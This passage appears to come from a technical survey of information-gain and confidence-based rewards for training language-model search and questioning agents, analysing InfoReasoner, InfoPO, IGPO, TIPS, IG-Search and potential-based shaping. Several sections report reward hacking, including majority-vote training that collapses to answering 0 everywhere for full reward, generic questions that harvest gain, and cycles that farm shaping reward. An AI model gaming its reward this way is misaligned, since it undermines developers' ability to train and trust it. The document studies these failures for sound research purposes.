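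In reinforcement learning, an intrinsic reward is one that the agent can compute without being told what success is. Burda and colleagues study such rewards because they want to use the many environments for which nobody has written a reward function. A curiosity reward could still be computed if the reference answers were deleted from a search agent's training data, but the outcome reward and the pointwise gain could not. Wang and colleagues themselves list "ground-truth awareness" first among the properties of their reward. The argument that the reward is intrinsic because it is computed from the policy's own probabilities also doesn't cover *CIGPO* or the method of Li and colleagues, which use other scoring models.

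The objection to calling the reward intrinsic is the stronger argument, because it concerns what the reward can be used for. The gain spreads the information in a known answer over the turns of a search, so it is a supervised reward even when the policy computes it. Calling it intrinsic wrongly suggests that it could train agents on questions without recorded answers. The term better fits rewards based on a language model's own uncertainty, which need no reference answer.

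## Measuring the gain without a reference answer

Many requests have no recorded answer, so a program can't compute the pointwise gain for them. A user may want two careers compared, or may write "book me a flight next week" without naming an airport or a budget. *Cycle-Consistent Search* (2026) trains search agents without reference answers because they are hard to supply at scale. Its reward depends on how accurately a model can reconstruct the question from the agent's trajectory. The method removes the final response and masks names in the queries, so the model has to rely mainly on the retrieved documents. This checks whether the agent found documents on the right subject, but a page with a false answer may make the question just as easy to reconstruct as a page with the true one.

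A program can also compute information gain without a reference answer by measuring a change in the model's own behaviour. Hu and colleagues' InfoReasoner framework includes a gain that is positive when documents make the model's answers agree with one another. *InfoPO* rewards an agent for asking a question if the user's reply changes what the agent does next.

### Rewarding agreement between sampled answers

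InfoReasoner estimates the policy's beliefs by sampling. The program asks the policy the question twelve times without documents and twelve times with the documents from a search. A smaller language model identifies answers that imply each other, and the program groups them. The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its answers. With H for the entropy over the groups, the answer-free gain is

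gain = H(question) − H(question and documents).

One example question in the paper is about the city where the band behind the album *Love Bites* formed. The band is Buzzcocks, and the reference answer is Bolton. The table groups twelve invented sample answers to this question. Each group's probability is its share of the twelve.

| Context | Bolton | Manchester | Leeds | Fall in entropy (nats) | Pointwise gain for Bolton (nats) |
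|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 6 | 4 | 2 | | |
| With a true document | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| With a false document | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0.72 | −1.79 |

The false document gets the same reward as the true one, because swapping the names of the groups doesn't change the entropy. Document A in the earlier four-answer example had the same effect when it made the agent more confident in a wrong answer.

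The theorems behind InfoReasoner do not prevent this, because they assume an agent that weighs each document by how reliable documents of that kind are. A model that trusts every page it reads violates this assumption, so false pages can reduce its entropy as much as true ones. The derivation also assumes that the model's reading of new evidence outweighs its prior beliefs, but Hu and colleagues concede that real models may show confirmation bias.

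For training, Hu and colleagues therefore use the pointwise gain for the group that matches the reference answer. (If none of the twelve answers matches, the logarithm is undefined, so an implementation has to substitute a minimum value.)

### Two published cases and the training results

Hu and colleagues present a gain of −0.915 as evidence that their method detects misleading documents. The question was whether *Instinct* and *Popular Mechanics* are both magazines, and the correct answer is yes. The search returned pages about the Crowded House song "Instinct", a concept from animal psychology and the magazine *Popular Mechanics*. The agent concluded that *Instinct* was a song and answered no. According to the paper, the negative score shows that the documents increased the model's uncertainty.

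But the published formula for the reward measures the probability of the correct answer, not uncertainty. A gain of −0.915 means that the probability of "yes" fell to about 40% of its earlier value. If "yes" and "no" are the only answers with any probability, entropy rose only if "yes" started above 71%. If "yes" started at 50%, it fell to 20% and entropy dropped by 0.19 nats, so the answer-free reward would have been positive for the same misleading search. This case shows that a reference answer can expose misleading evidence, but not whether entropy would have done so.

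The other case has a gain of 0.808. The agent searched for the actor who plays the hitman in *The Hitman's Bodyguard* and found pages that list Samuel L. Jackson, the correct answer, among the film's stars. It then answered Gary Oldman. An outcome reward would give this trajectory zero, but the search still earned credit because the probability of the correct group more than doubled. Entropy could not have distinguished this search from one that shifted the model's answers toward Oldman, since both could make the sampled answers agree.

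In the main experiments, InfoReasoner with a 3B model averaged 34.6% exact match on the seven question sets that Wang and colleagues also used for IGPO, compared with 29.9% without the gain. The improvement varied erratically with the weight of the gain.

| Weight of the gain | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average exact match (%) | 29.9 | 32.7 | 31.5 | 34.6 | 30.4 | 32.0 |

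Every positive weight helped, but the uneven results suggest that differences of a point or two are due to chance. Hu and colleagues also appear to have picked the weight of 0.6 on the same question sets they used for the final comparison, which would favour their method.

The 7B model averaged 39.1%, against 36.9% for AutoRefine, the best competing method. But the competing scores are low. Hu and colleagues list the 3B base version of AutoRefine at 21.7%, while Liang and colleagues measured 40.5% on the same question sets. A limit of two search turns may explain part of the difference. When Hu and colleagues allowed more turns, InfoReasoner still led Search-R1, by 42.6% to 34.6% on HotpotQA and by 39.5% to 30.1% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

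Sampling and comparing the answers took 226 of the 472 seconds in an average training step, making training 1.9 times as long. The program averages the gains of all searches in a trajectory, multiplies the average by 0.6 and adds the result to the exact-match score. GRPO then gives every token in the trajectory the same advantage. The gain can therefore distinguish between trajectories when every attempt fails, but useful searches get no more credit than the other searches in the same trajectory.

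The algorithm also measures the gain from each search's documents against the question alone, ignoring what the agent had already found. In the *Love Bites* example, one document identifies the band as Buzzcocks and the other gives the place where the band formed. The gain from both documents together was higher than the sum of their separate gains. Hu and colleagues take this as support for their reward, but an average of separate gains leaves out this combined effect.

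All of these results come from the reward that uses the reference answer. They support measuring an answer's probability by its meaning, but give little evidence of how well a policy would learn from the fall in entropy.

### Rewarding replies that change the next action

*InfoPO* trains agents that have to find out what a user wants. The agent asks a question, the user replies, and the agent writes its next action, for example another question or a database query. The program scores that action twice by teacher forcing, once with the user's reply in the context and once with the text "No information found." in its place. If the action has L tokens, the reward for asking the question is

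r = [ln p(next action | history, reply) − ln p(next action | history, placeholder)] / L.

Suppose an agent asks a customer for an order number and then looks up that order. The number is far more probable with the customer's reply than without it, so the question earns a high reward. It would earn the same reward if the customer had given the wrong number.

The paper offers a proof that this reward averages to the mutual information between reply and action. The proof leaves out the division by L and compares the agent's behaviour after the actual reply with its average behaviour over all possible replies. The program instead compares the behaviour after the actual reply with the behaviour after the placeholder, "No information found." This adds the KL divergence between the average behaviour and the behaviour after the placeholder. Suppose a question always gets the reply "Yes, go on". The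 reply carries no information, but the agent will probably act differently than it would after a failed request, so the question still earns a reward. Four different placeholders gave similar average rewards, between 0.193 and 0.220, so the exact wording seems to matter little. The test does not show how much of each average came from the KL term.

A second theorem gives the least information an agent needs for a given success rate. For example, for an agent to identify one of ten equally likely intentions with 90% success, its replies and actions must share at least 1.76 nats of information. An agent can exceed this minimum and still fail, because the total also includes information unrelated to the user's intention.

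*InfoPO* normalizes the gains and the outcome rewards separately and combines them with a "gate". If s is the standard deviation of the outcome rewards in a group, the weight of the gain is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(s/T)),

where T is a fixed setting. The gain has the most influence when all attempts have the same outcome, which at the start of training happened in 31% to 76% of groups for the 7B model, depending on the benchmark. For rewards of 0 or 1, s is at most 0.5. With the T of 0.05 used for customer-service tasks, the gate then reduces the gain to almost nothing. With the T of 0.5 used on the other benchmarks, it reduces the weight only from 0.50 to 0.27.

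The experiments covered planning, guessing and persuasion games, programming with a simulated user, and customer service. The table gives the average of 13 scores.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Best competing reinforcement-learning method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| *InfoPO* | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| *InfoPO* without the gate | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| Gain only, no outcome reward | 0.312 | 0.319 |

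When trained on the gain alone, the 7B model improved a little and the 4B model ended slightly below its untrained score. (One of the reported 7B scores must be wrong, because a model can't pass every test on 34.2% of programming tasks while passing only 28.5% of each task's tests on average.) *InfoPO* computes the gain without a reference answer, but its success depends on outcome rewards, which need a task that a program can check.

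### Broad questions as a way to earn the reward

A policy might learn to ask "Could you tell me more?" at every turn, because long replies change its next action whether or not they help with the task. *InfoPO* tests for this by comparing such generic questions with targeted ones, which ask for a specific item the task requires, such as an order number or an email address. Long replies could raise the reward for either kind, so the paper also pairs targeted and generic questions with replies of similar length and averages the difference in gain.

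| Measure | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the 10% of turns with the highest gain | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among these turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Mean gain of targeted questions | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Mean gain of generic questions | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Targeted minus generic, at similar response length | 0.319 | −0.055 |
| Correlation between response length and gain | 0.157 | 0.352 |
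| Average number of turns | 10.4 | 13.5 |

With the gate, targeted questions earn about 0.16 more than generic ones, and the difference doubles to 0.32 when the lengths are similar. Length therefore does not explain their advantage, and probably reduced it. Without the gate, generic questions earn slightly more even at similar lengths, so removing the gate did more than encourage long replies.

Both versions use the same formula for the gain but weight it differently relative to the outcome reward, and this was enough to change which questions the formula favoured. The formula has no built-in preference for useful questions, because it depends on how the policy reacts to the replies. In these experiments, the outcome reward kept the gain tied to the task. The diagnostic does not cover training with the gain alone, which is the setting closest to a conversation whose success nobody can check.

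### The majority answer as a substitute

Another option is to let the model supply the missing reference answer. The program samples several answers to a question, takes the most common one as ŷ, and computes the pointwise gain for it:

g = ln p(ŷ | d) − ln p(ŷ).

If the program takes the vote before the search, documents that support the model's initial answer earn the most reward. If it takes the vote afterwards, the reward goes to the documents that led the model to its final answer, even if they are false. Combining the answers from several trajectories can help if their errors are independent. For a question with two possible answers, the majority of five independent attempts is right 68% of the time if each attempt is right with probability 0.6, but only 32% of the time if that probability is 0.4. But search agents' errors are unlikely to be independent, because attempts at the same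 question often retrieve the same pages.

Most experiments with majority answers use them for the outcome reward instead, so an answer gets a reward of 1 if it agrees with the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

This also explains why such training can help at first. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, its most likely answer is correct, and it gives that answer 70% of the time. On the other 40, its most likely answer is wrong, and it answers correctly only 20% of the time. Its average accuracy is 50%. If training makes the model always give its most likely answer, accuracy rises to 60%, although the model has learned no new facts and now gets the 40 harder questions wrong every time. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves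 Reasoning* (2025) reports such an improvement from rewarding low entropy in the model's own outputs, without any external supervision.

### How training on confidence collapses

Longer training tends to reverse the improvement. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared several rewards based on a model's confidence or agreement with itself, and found that they eventually collapsed no matter how the researchers tuned the training. The form of the collapse depended on the reward. Majority voting and one measure of certainty degraded slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

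Rewarding the probability of the whole output made the outputs too short. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a joint probability of 0.36, while five tokens at 0.90 each reach 0.59, so a short answer can score higher even if the model is less sure of each token. Rewarding low average entropy per token made the outputs too long and repetitive, because repeated phrases are easy to predict and lower the average entropy.

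In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3B model trained with majority voting on science problems ended up giving the same answer to unrelated questions. At step 846, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, then answered 0. Both attempts earned the full reward of 1.0 because all the other attempts also answered 0.

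*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains why a model can end up giving the same answer to every problem. A change that makes "0" more likely everywhere is rewarded on every problem, while a change specific to one problem is rewarded only on that problem, so adding training problems strengthens the shared change. The paper cites an earlier finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. In its own experiments, removing the shared part of the update prevented the collapse, and adding it back caused the collapse again.

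A reward for falling entropy partly protects against this outcome, because a policy that always answers 0 has no uncertainty before or after a search and so earns no gain. A policy could still earn a high gain by giving varied answers without documents and the same answer with any document. InfoReasoner uses different prompts for the two cases, so a model could learn to tell them apart. But the training update does not act directly on the sampled answers, so this behaviour would have to develop indirectly.

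### When confidence can replace correctness

If the model's probabilities are accurate, the fall in entropy and the pointwise gain have the same average, so leaving out the reference answer doesn't change the average reward. Suppose a model considers two answers equally likely, and a page moves it to 90% for one of them. If the answer favored by such pages is correct 90% of the time, the average pointwise gain is 0.37 nats, the same as the fall in entropy. If it is correct only 40% of the time, the average pointwise gain is −0.73 nats, but the entropy still falls by 0.37. The answer-free reward is the same in both cases because it depends only on the model's probabilities.

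Training can also make the beliefs less accurate. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared training on true answers with training on majority answers. With majority answers, performance improved at first and then fell rapidly. The majority answers had been getting less accurate before the fall, because training reinforced wrong answers, which then won more of the later votes. Leaving out the questions with wrong majority answers made training stable. Identifying those questions requires the true answers, so the paper turns to acquiring true labels for selected questions.

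## When the extra reward changes which policy is best

Most search agents that earn a reward for information gain also earn an outcome reward, and training maximizes the sum of the two. The policy with the highest sum need not be the one that answers the most questions correctly. This problem long predates search agents. In a well-known reinforcement-learning experiment from the 1990s, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal earned an extra reward whenever it moved closer. It received no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward on every lap.

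Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some of these failures to the form of the extra reward and described a form that avoids them. The designer attaches a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state s. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. For a search agent, the state is the text in its context, and each turn is a step to a longer text.

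### Why the payments cancel

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. Discounting multiplies the second payment by γ, the third by γ², and so on, so the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum *telescopes*, meaning that these terms cancel.

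If every final state has a potential of zero, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so this sum is the same for every policy, and the policy with the highest expected outcome reward also has the highest expected total. The same holds from any later state, because the extra rewards still to come add up to minus that state's potential. In the bicycle example, the agent would lose as much reward riding away from the goal as it gained riding back, so a full lap would add nothing.

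Without discounting, any fixed final potential leaves the best policy unchanged, because it adds the same amount to every trajectory. With γ below 1, a fixed final potential c contributes γ^N c, which depends on the trajectory's length N. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) examines the condition on final potentials for tasks that end, where they must be zero to guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

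Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward gives the guarantee if the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that this holds even if the guarantee only has to cover a much smaller set of environments.

### The last score remains

IGPO's gain has almost this form. Its potential is ℓ, the average log-probability of the reference answer, and γ is 1. Over n searches, the gains before normalization add up to

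[ℓ(1) − ℓ(0)] + [ℓ(2) − ℓ(1)] + … + [ℓ(n) − ℓ(n − 1)] = ℓ(n) − ℓ(0).

All trajectories for a question share the same first score, ℓ(0), but their last scores differ. In trajectory A of the invented example below, the agent finds weak evidence but answers correctly, perhaps partly from memory. In trajectory B, it finds strong evidence but misreads it.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 1 | 0 |
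| Score before the first search | −3 | −3 |
| Score after the last search | −2 | −0.2 |
| Sum of gains | 1 | 2.8 |
| Total reward | 2 | 2.8 |
| Closing payment (0 minus the last score) | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total with the closing payment | 4 | 3 |

Setting the final potential to zero adds a last term that brings the extra reward to 3 for both trajectories, so only the outcome reward determines which one scores higher. Without that term, the trajectory with the wrong answer gets more total reward.

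Multiplying each gain by a weight α below about 0.56 would also put A ahead here. But policies are compared by their average reward, and a small weight can still change which policy is best. Suppose one policy answers 60% of questions correctly with an average last score of −2, and another answers 58% correctly with an average last score of −1. With α = 0.1, the second policy gets a higher average reward (0.58 − 0.10 = 0.48) than the first (0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40). These figures leave out the first score, which is the same for both policies.

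Li and colleagues, who add the gain to a teacher's feedback, cite Ng and colleagues to argue that telescoping protects their training from collapse. But Li and colleagues' own derivation shows that the sum of gains changes what the student learns. In an idealized version of the method, the student's target is the teacher's probability for a trajectory multiplied by Ψ^α, where Ψ is roughly the typical per-token probability of the reference answer after the last search. If the teacher considers two trajectories equally likely and they end with Ψ values of 0.8 and 0.1, a weight α of 0.5 makes the first 2.8 times as likely as the second in the target.

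Li and colleagues want this effect, and a designer who cares about well-supported answers might also prefer a reward that gives credit for B's evidence. Supporting answers well is a legitimate goal, but it differs from answering correctly, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### TIPS and its results

Xie and colleagues present turn-level gains explicitly as potential-based shaping in a method called TIPS (Turn-Level Information-Potential Reward Shaping). Their scoring model is a frozen copy of the policy, which the program replaces with the current policy at intervals, typically every 200 training steps. The potential is the log-probability that this model assigns to any of the M accepted answers:

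Φ(S) = ln [p(answer 1 | S) + … + p(answer M | S)].

Unlike IGPO, TIPS does not divide by the length of the answer. (The published pseudo-code averages the log-probabilities of the accepted answers instead. For two answers with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, the formula gives −0.69 and the pseudo-code −3.80. Either version can serve as a potential, because both depend only on the text.)

Each turn consists of a thought, a query and search results. The reward for turn k is α[Φ(S_k) − Φ(S_(k−1))], where S_k is the context after that turn. Xie and colleagues choose α so that the average size of this reward is about 0.2, compared with 1 for a correct final answer.

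They train with PPO, which uses a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward still to come from any point in the text. A token's advantage is the reward that followed it minus the critic's prediction.

The table shows averages over the same seven question sets that IGPO's tests used, for Qwen2.5 instruct models.

| Training | Exact match, 3B | F1, 3B | Exact match, 7B | F1, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
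| GRPO | 30.86 | 38.55 | 28.54 | 35.49 |
| PPO | 30.15 | 37.32 | 37.28 | 45.07 |
| PPO with rule-based turn rewards | 28.19 | 34.39 | 29.49 | 36.57 |
| TIPS | 33.60 | 41.12 | 41.71 | 51.24 |

For the 7B model, TIPS improved exact match over PPO by an average of 7.0 points on the four multi-hop sets and 1.0 point on the other three. It also beat PPO on three other models, with relative gains of 7% to 34%. On BrowseComp-Plus, a much harder test of long searches, Qwen3-4B answered 9.4% of questions correctly when trained with TIPS and 6.8% when trained with PPO. Scoring the answers lengthened each training step by 16% to 18%.

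The rule-based rewards give a fixed bonus for each search that runs without an error, and one version adds a second bonus if the reference answer appears in the results. These bonuses aren't differences of potentials, so an agent can earn them again by repeating a search. The rule-based rewards did worse than the outcome reward alone at both model sizes, and the version with the second bonus often collapsed at 7B. Xie and colleagues did not test whether repeated searches were the cause.

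The GRPO scores are weak evidence for TIPS because the GRPO training run collapsed after about 320 steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained their own GRPO baseline with the same two models and a similar search tool. It scored well above TIPS at 3B but below TIPS at 7B. RLOO, a related algorithm that also compares attempts within a group, reached 40.6% at 7B, about one point below TIPS. These comparisons are rough because the two teams used different training budgets and search limits, but they suggest that better-tuned training on the outcome reward alone could achieve much of the same improvement.

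### Whether TIPS leaves the best policy unchanged

Xie and colleagues claim that their reward preserves the best policy. Their proof assumes that the potential Φ is zero in the final state. They state that subtracting a constant from Φ can always achieve this, but no single constant works for both trajectories A and B, which end at −2 and −0.2. Subtracting a different constant for each trajectory doesn't help either, because each gain is a difference in Φ. The constant cancels, and the gains still sum to 1 for A and 2.8 for B.

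To meet the condition, the program has to set the final state's value to zero, regardless of the model's score for the text, and add the resulting difference to the last turn's reward. The published pseudo-code scores the context after every segment and takes the differences, but never sets the last value to zero. If the experiments followed it, the agents trained on the outcome reward plus α times the last score, and the guarantee did not apply to them.

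Setting the final potential to zero would restore the guarantee that the extra reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it might remove most of the benefit. TIPS computes each advantage from all the rewards that follow a token, without discounting. With a final potential of zero, the extra rewards after any token in turn k would add up to −αΦ(S_(k−1)). This sum depends only on the text before the turn, so an accurate critic would predict it, and subtracting that prediction would leave the same advantages as in ordinary PPO.

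The improvement over PPO therefore has two likely explanations. The first is that shaping may make the critic's task easier, which matters because real critics are inaccurate. If αΦ roughly tracks the chance of success, the remaining reward that the critic must predict varies less from state to state. The second is that the last score may have acted as a graded outcome reward, which distinguishes a failed attempt with good evidence from one with none. Xie and colleagues did not compare versions with and without the closing term, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

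Two of their other experiments bear on the question. When they let the average gain per turn grow to between 0.3 and 1.0, most of the benefit disappeared, and Qwen3-4B did 3.4% worse than with PPO. They explain that a large gain competes with the outcome reward. If the gain came from a true potential with a closed end, it could slow learning but not compete with that reward. When they used Llama 3.1 8B as the scoring model instead, the 7B policy fell from 41.7% to 29.0%, below PPO's 37.3%. Both results are what one would expect if the gain had become part of the goal. A noisy potential could also produce them within 500 steps, because policy invariance concerns the best possible policy, not how quickly training approaches it.

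The same difficulty affects groups in which every attempt fails. With a closed end, the extra reward adds up to the same total for every trajectory in the group. If GRPO scores whole trajectories, subtracting the group mean removes that total, and the group still provides no signal. Learning from such a group requires ranking trajectories by something other than correct answers, such as their last scores, and that loses the guarantee.

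Reward shaping that is guaranteed not to change which policy is best can still help in other settings. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts curiosity rewards into potential-based form, which provides this guarantee. In two small test environments, the conversion kept an agent from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training.

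### A potential that changes during training

With a closed end, replacing the scoring model between batches does no harm by itself, because the potential is fixed within a batch and all trajectories for a question still receive the same extra total. Xie and colleagues make this argument and add that the critic needs time to adjust after each replacement. Accuracy was highest when the scoring model was replaced about every 200 steps, and lower when it stayed frozen for the whole run. With an open end, each replacement also changes how much the final evidence is worth, which changes the goal.

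A change in the middle of a trajectory can also break the telescoping. Suppose version 1 of the scoring model computes the first gain and version 2 computes the second. The sum is

[Φ₁(S₁) − Φ₁(S₀)] + [Φ₂(S₂) − Φ₂(S₁)].

The two scores of S₁ no longer cancel, and their difference depends on what the agent found in its first search. Storing the old score and subtracting it fixes this, so the second gain becomes Φ₂(S₂) − Φ₁(S₁). *Calculus on MDPs* rederives this extension of shaping to potentials that change over time.

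*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) also claims policy invariance, for a potential based on the facts an agent has recorded. A fact counts in the agent's favour if the attempts that recorded it succeeded more often than the group as a whole. The potential therefore depends on the outcomes of the attempts it helps to reward, and its final value isn't fixed. The method also adds each change in potential to the advantage of the steps that produced it, without the later changes that would cancel it. A 7B model trained this way averaged 51.2% exact match, 3.2 points above the best competing method, but the theorem by Ng and colleagues doesn't explain the improvement.

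### How normalization makes the number of turns matter

Many methods normalize the gains within a group, as IGPO does. If μ is the mean of all the gains in the group and σ is their standard deviation, the normalized gains of a trajectory with n searches add up to

[ℓ(n) − ℓ(0) − nμ] / σ.

The scores still telescope, but the mean is now subtracted once per search. Each additional search therefore changes the sum by −μ/σ, which lowers it if μ is positive and raises it if μ is negative.

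Suppose one trajectory has two gains of 1 and another has four gains of 0.5, so both raise the score by 2 nats. The six gains have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so the normalized gains sum to +2.8 for the short trajectory and −2.8 for the long one. If the gains were the same size but negative, the long trajectory would have +2.8. Normalization would therefore favour agents that search more when most searches in a group lower the score.

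Closing the trajectories before normalization doesn't solve this. Each trajectory then has n + 1 rewards that add up to −ℓ(0), which is positive because log-probabilities are negative, so the mean reward μ is also positive. The normalized sum is [−ℓ(0) − (n + 1)μ]/σ, so shorter trajectories always get a higher total reward.

Dividing by σ can also make trivial differences in gain as large as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues limit this by never dividing by less than 0.25. They also give every trajectory three search slots, padding it with zero gains for any searches it didn't use. For each slot, they add up the gains from that slot to the end and compare the sum with those of other trajectories at the same slot, so the number of searches no longer enters the formula. They warn that dividing the total by the number of searches would reward an agent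 for stopping after one lucky result. Their GRPO agents and the agents trained with their own method all learned to use the full three searches, so the experiments do not show how much the padding matters.

### Profitable cycles

Some programs set negative gains to zero so that a temporary setback doesn't discourage exploration. Gains and losses then no longer cancel. Suppose a score falls from −1 to −2 and then rises back to −1. The gains of −1 and +1 normally add up to zero. If the negative gain is set to zero, the agent earns 1 nat for returning to where it started, and it can repeat the cycle. An agent that starts at −2 and has ten turns can collect five such rises. With α = 0.2, together they earn as much reward as a correct answer.

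Unlike the bicycle, a search agent never returns to exactly the same state, because its context only grows. Its score can still go up and down, for example if it alternates between pages that support the reference answer and pages that contradict it. If the scoring model also reads the agent's thoughts, the agent could name a likely answer in one turn and cast doubt on it in the next. Training may not find such a cycle, though *InfoPO*'s agents did drift into longer conversations when the information-gain reward had too much weight.

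Limiting both gains and losses has a similar flaw. Wang, Wang and colleagues give the example of three searches that take the score from −8 to −4, then to −7, where it stays. The gains are +4, −3 and 0, a total of +1. If the program limits each gain to between −2 and +2, the total is zero and the first search gets no credit for the overall progress. The same limit can also reward a cycle. If the score falls by 4 nats in one turn and recovers in two steps of 2 nats, the total reward is −2 + 2 + 2 = 2, even though the score ends where it started.

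They compared this version with one that adds up the full gains and limits only the normalized result. Exact match was 0.2 points higher with full gains at 3B and 1.0 point higher at 7B, but F1 at 3B was a point higher with limited gains. The broken telescoping therefore did little measurable damage with at most three searches, which allow few cycles.

Xie and colleagues tested another way to avoid negative rewards, which rewards the agent only when the score exceeds its previous maximum in the trajectory. A cycle between −1 and −2 earns nothing after the score first reaches −1. The extra rewards add up to the highest score reached minus the first score. Xie and colleagues claim policy invariance here too, but the highest score depends on what the agent does, so the extra reward can still change which policy is best. An agent that finds the answer and then abandons it also keeps all the extra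 reward it earned. The 7B model trained this way reached 35.2% exact match, compared with 37.3% for PPO without any gain and 40.9% for the ordinary gain. They suspect that the negative gains carried useful information.

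## Errors of the scoring model and of the reference answer

Potential-based shaping keeps its guarantee even when the potential is inaccurate, because the scores cancel. But errors in the scoring model's probabilities or in the reference answer can still make the gain a poor measure of evidence. An uninformative document can then earn a reward, and a document that answers the question can receive a penalty.

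### The average gain under an imperfect scoring model

Let p stand for the correct probabilities and q for those of the scoring model. The gain of a document d for the correct answer y* is then

ln [q(y* | d) / q(y*)] = ln [p(y* | d) / p(y*)] + ln [p(y*) / q(y*)] − ln [p(y* | d) / q(y* | d)].

Averaged over questions and documents, this becomes

average gain = I(Y; D) + D(p before ‖ q before) − average D(p after ‖ q after),

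where "before" and "after" refer to reading the document. An error in the model's belief before reading raises the average gain, and an error after reading lowers it. Without either error, the average is the mutual information.

Suppose the answers to a set of questions are yes and no equally often, but the scoring model initially gives yes a probability of 0.9 and no a probability of 0.1. A search returns an irrelevant document that happens to move both probabilities to 0.5. The gain is ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 1.61 if the answer is no and ln(0.5 / 0.9) = −0.59 if it is yes. The average reward is therefore 0.51 nats, entirely because of the model's initial bias.

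Whether a method gives this reward depends on the context it uses for comparison. IG-Search compares the retrieved documents with random ones, so the gain is zero if any unrelated text moves the model to 0.5. IGPO compares the first search with the bare question, so it would give the reward. Subtracting the group's mean gain removes the effect when first searches are compared with each other, but they still look better than later searches.

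In methods that compare each turn with the previous one, an error that lowers one gain can raise the next. Suppose the model starts at 0.5 for yes and 0.5 for no, an irrelevant first document moves yes to 0.9, and an irrelevant second document moves it back to 0.5. If both answers are equally likely to be correct, the average gain is −0.51 for the first search and +0.51 for the second. The total is correctly zero, but the second search is rewarded for undoing the scoring model's error.

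### Answers the model already knows

When the scoring model knows the answer, a relevant document can add little, and small side effects determine the sign of the gain. In Liang and colleagues' Eiffel Tower example, the gain was −0.24, even though the agent's summary after the real passage gave 1889 as the year of completion. They attribute this to the other dates in the passage diluting what the model already knew, but they did not rescore the answer without those dates, so this remains a plausible guess. In their example about the capital of France, the agent named Paris in its thought before it searched. The comparison context keeps that thought, so no document could have produced a large gain.

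IG-Search therefore sets gains between −0.5 and 0.5 nats per token to zero. This filter affected 36% of searches at step 50 of training and 28% at step 200. Average exact match was 0.430 with the filter and 0.416 without it. The difference is probably real, since it is almost three times the standard deviation between repeated runs of the full method (0.005). However, the version without the filter appears to have been trained only once.

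The filter depends on the size of the gain rather than on whether the model could already predict the answer without the search, so it also discards small gains from useful searches. This probably affects later searches most. During training, the average gain rose from 0.45 to 0.92 for the first search in a trajectory, but only from about zero to 0.32 for the second. A program could test more directly for answers the model can already predict by using the answer's log-probability with random documents, which it already computes. That was −0.18 per token for the Eiffel Tower and −3.54 for Wundt's father.

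Larger negative gains pass the filter. About 27% of searches had a gain below −0.5 throughout training, and IG-Search reduces these gains to a tenth of their size. Some presumably come from poor queries and others from errors of the scoring model, but the gain alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Extreme values

Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so a gain can be very large when the answer was almost impossible before the search. IG-Search compresses a gain g whose size exceeds 3 nats per token to

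sign(g) × [3 + ln(1 + |g| − 3)].

This *soft clipping* turns a gain of 5 into 4.1 and a gain of 10 into 5.1, so larger gains still earn larger rewards. Without it, exact match fell from 0.430 to 0.420. Liang and colleagues call extreme gains infrequent, but they report that the clipping applied to 15% of searches at step 50 and 20% at step 200.

Another option is to use only the order of the scores. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes NOVER, a method that ranks the attempts at a question by how well each predicts the reference answer. Extreme scores then do no harm, but a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one.

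The way a program combines the token probabilities also matters. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares two answers, with token probabilities of (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The table adds a third case, in which the model now gives the first token a high probability.

| Token probabilities | Product | Average log-probability | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.006 | −1.69 | 0.54 |
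| 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.032 | −1.15 | 0.55 |
| 0.90, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.567 | −0.19 | 0.83 |

Raising the opening token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 increases the average log-probability by 0.54, enough to pass IG-Search's filter. The step from 0.05 to 0.90 matters much more, but increases it by 0.96. The average probability hardly changes in the first step, but easy tokens can keep it high even when the model has the wrong answer. In the first row, it is above one half although the model gives the answer's opening token only a 1% chance.

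### The answer's probability as the whole reward

Researchers have also used the probability of the reference answer as the main or only reward for reasoning problems that don't involve search. These experiments test the scoring more directly than those with search agents, because no outcome reward corrects scoring errors.

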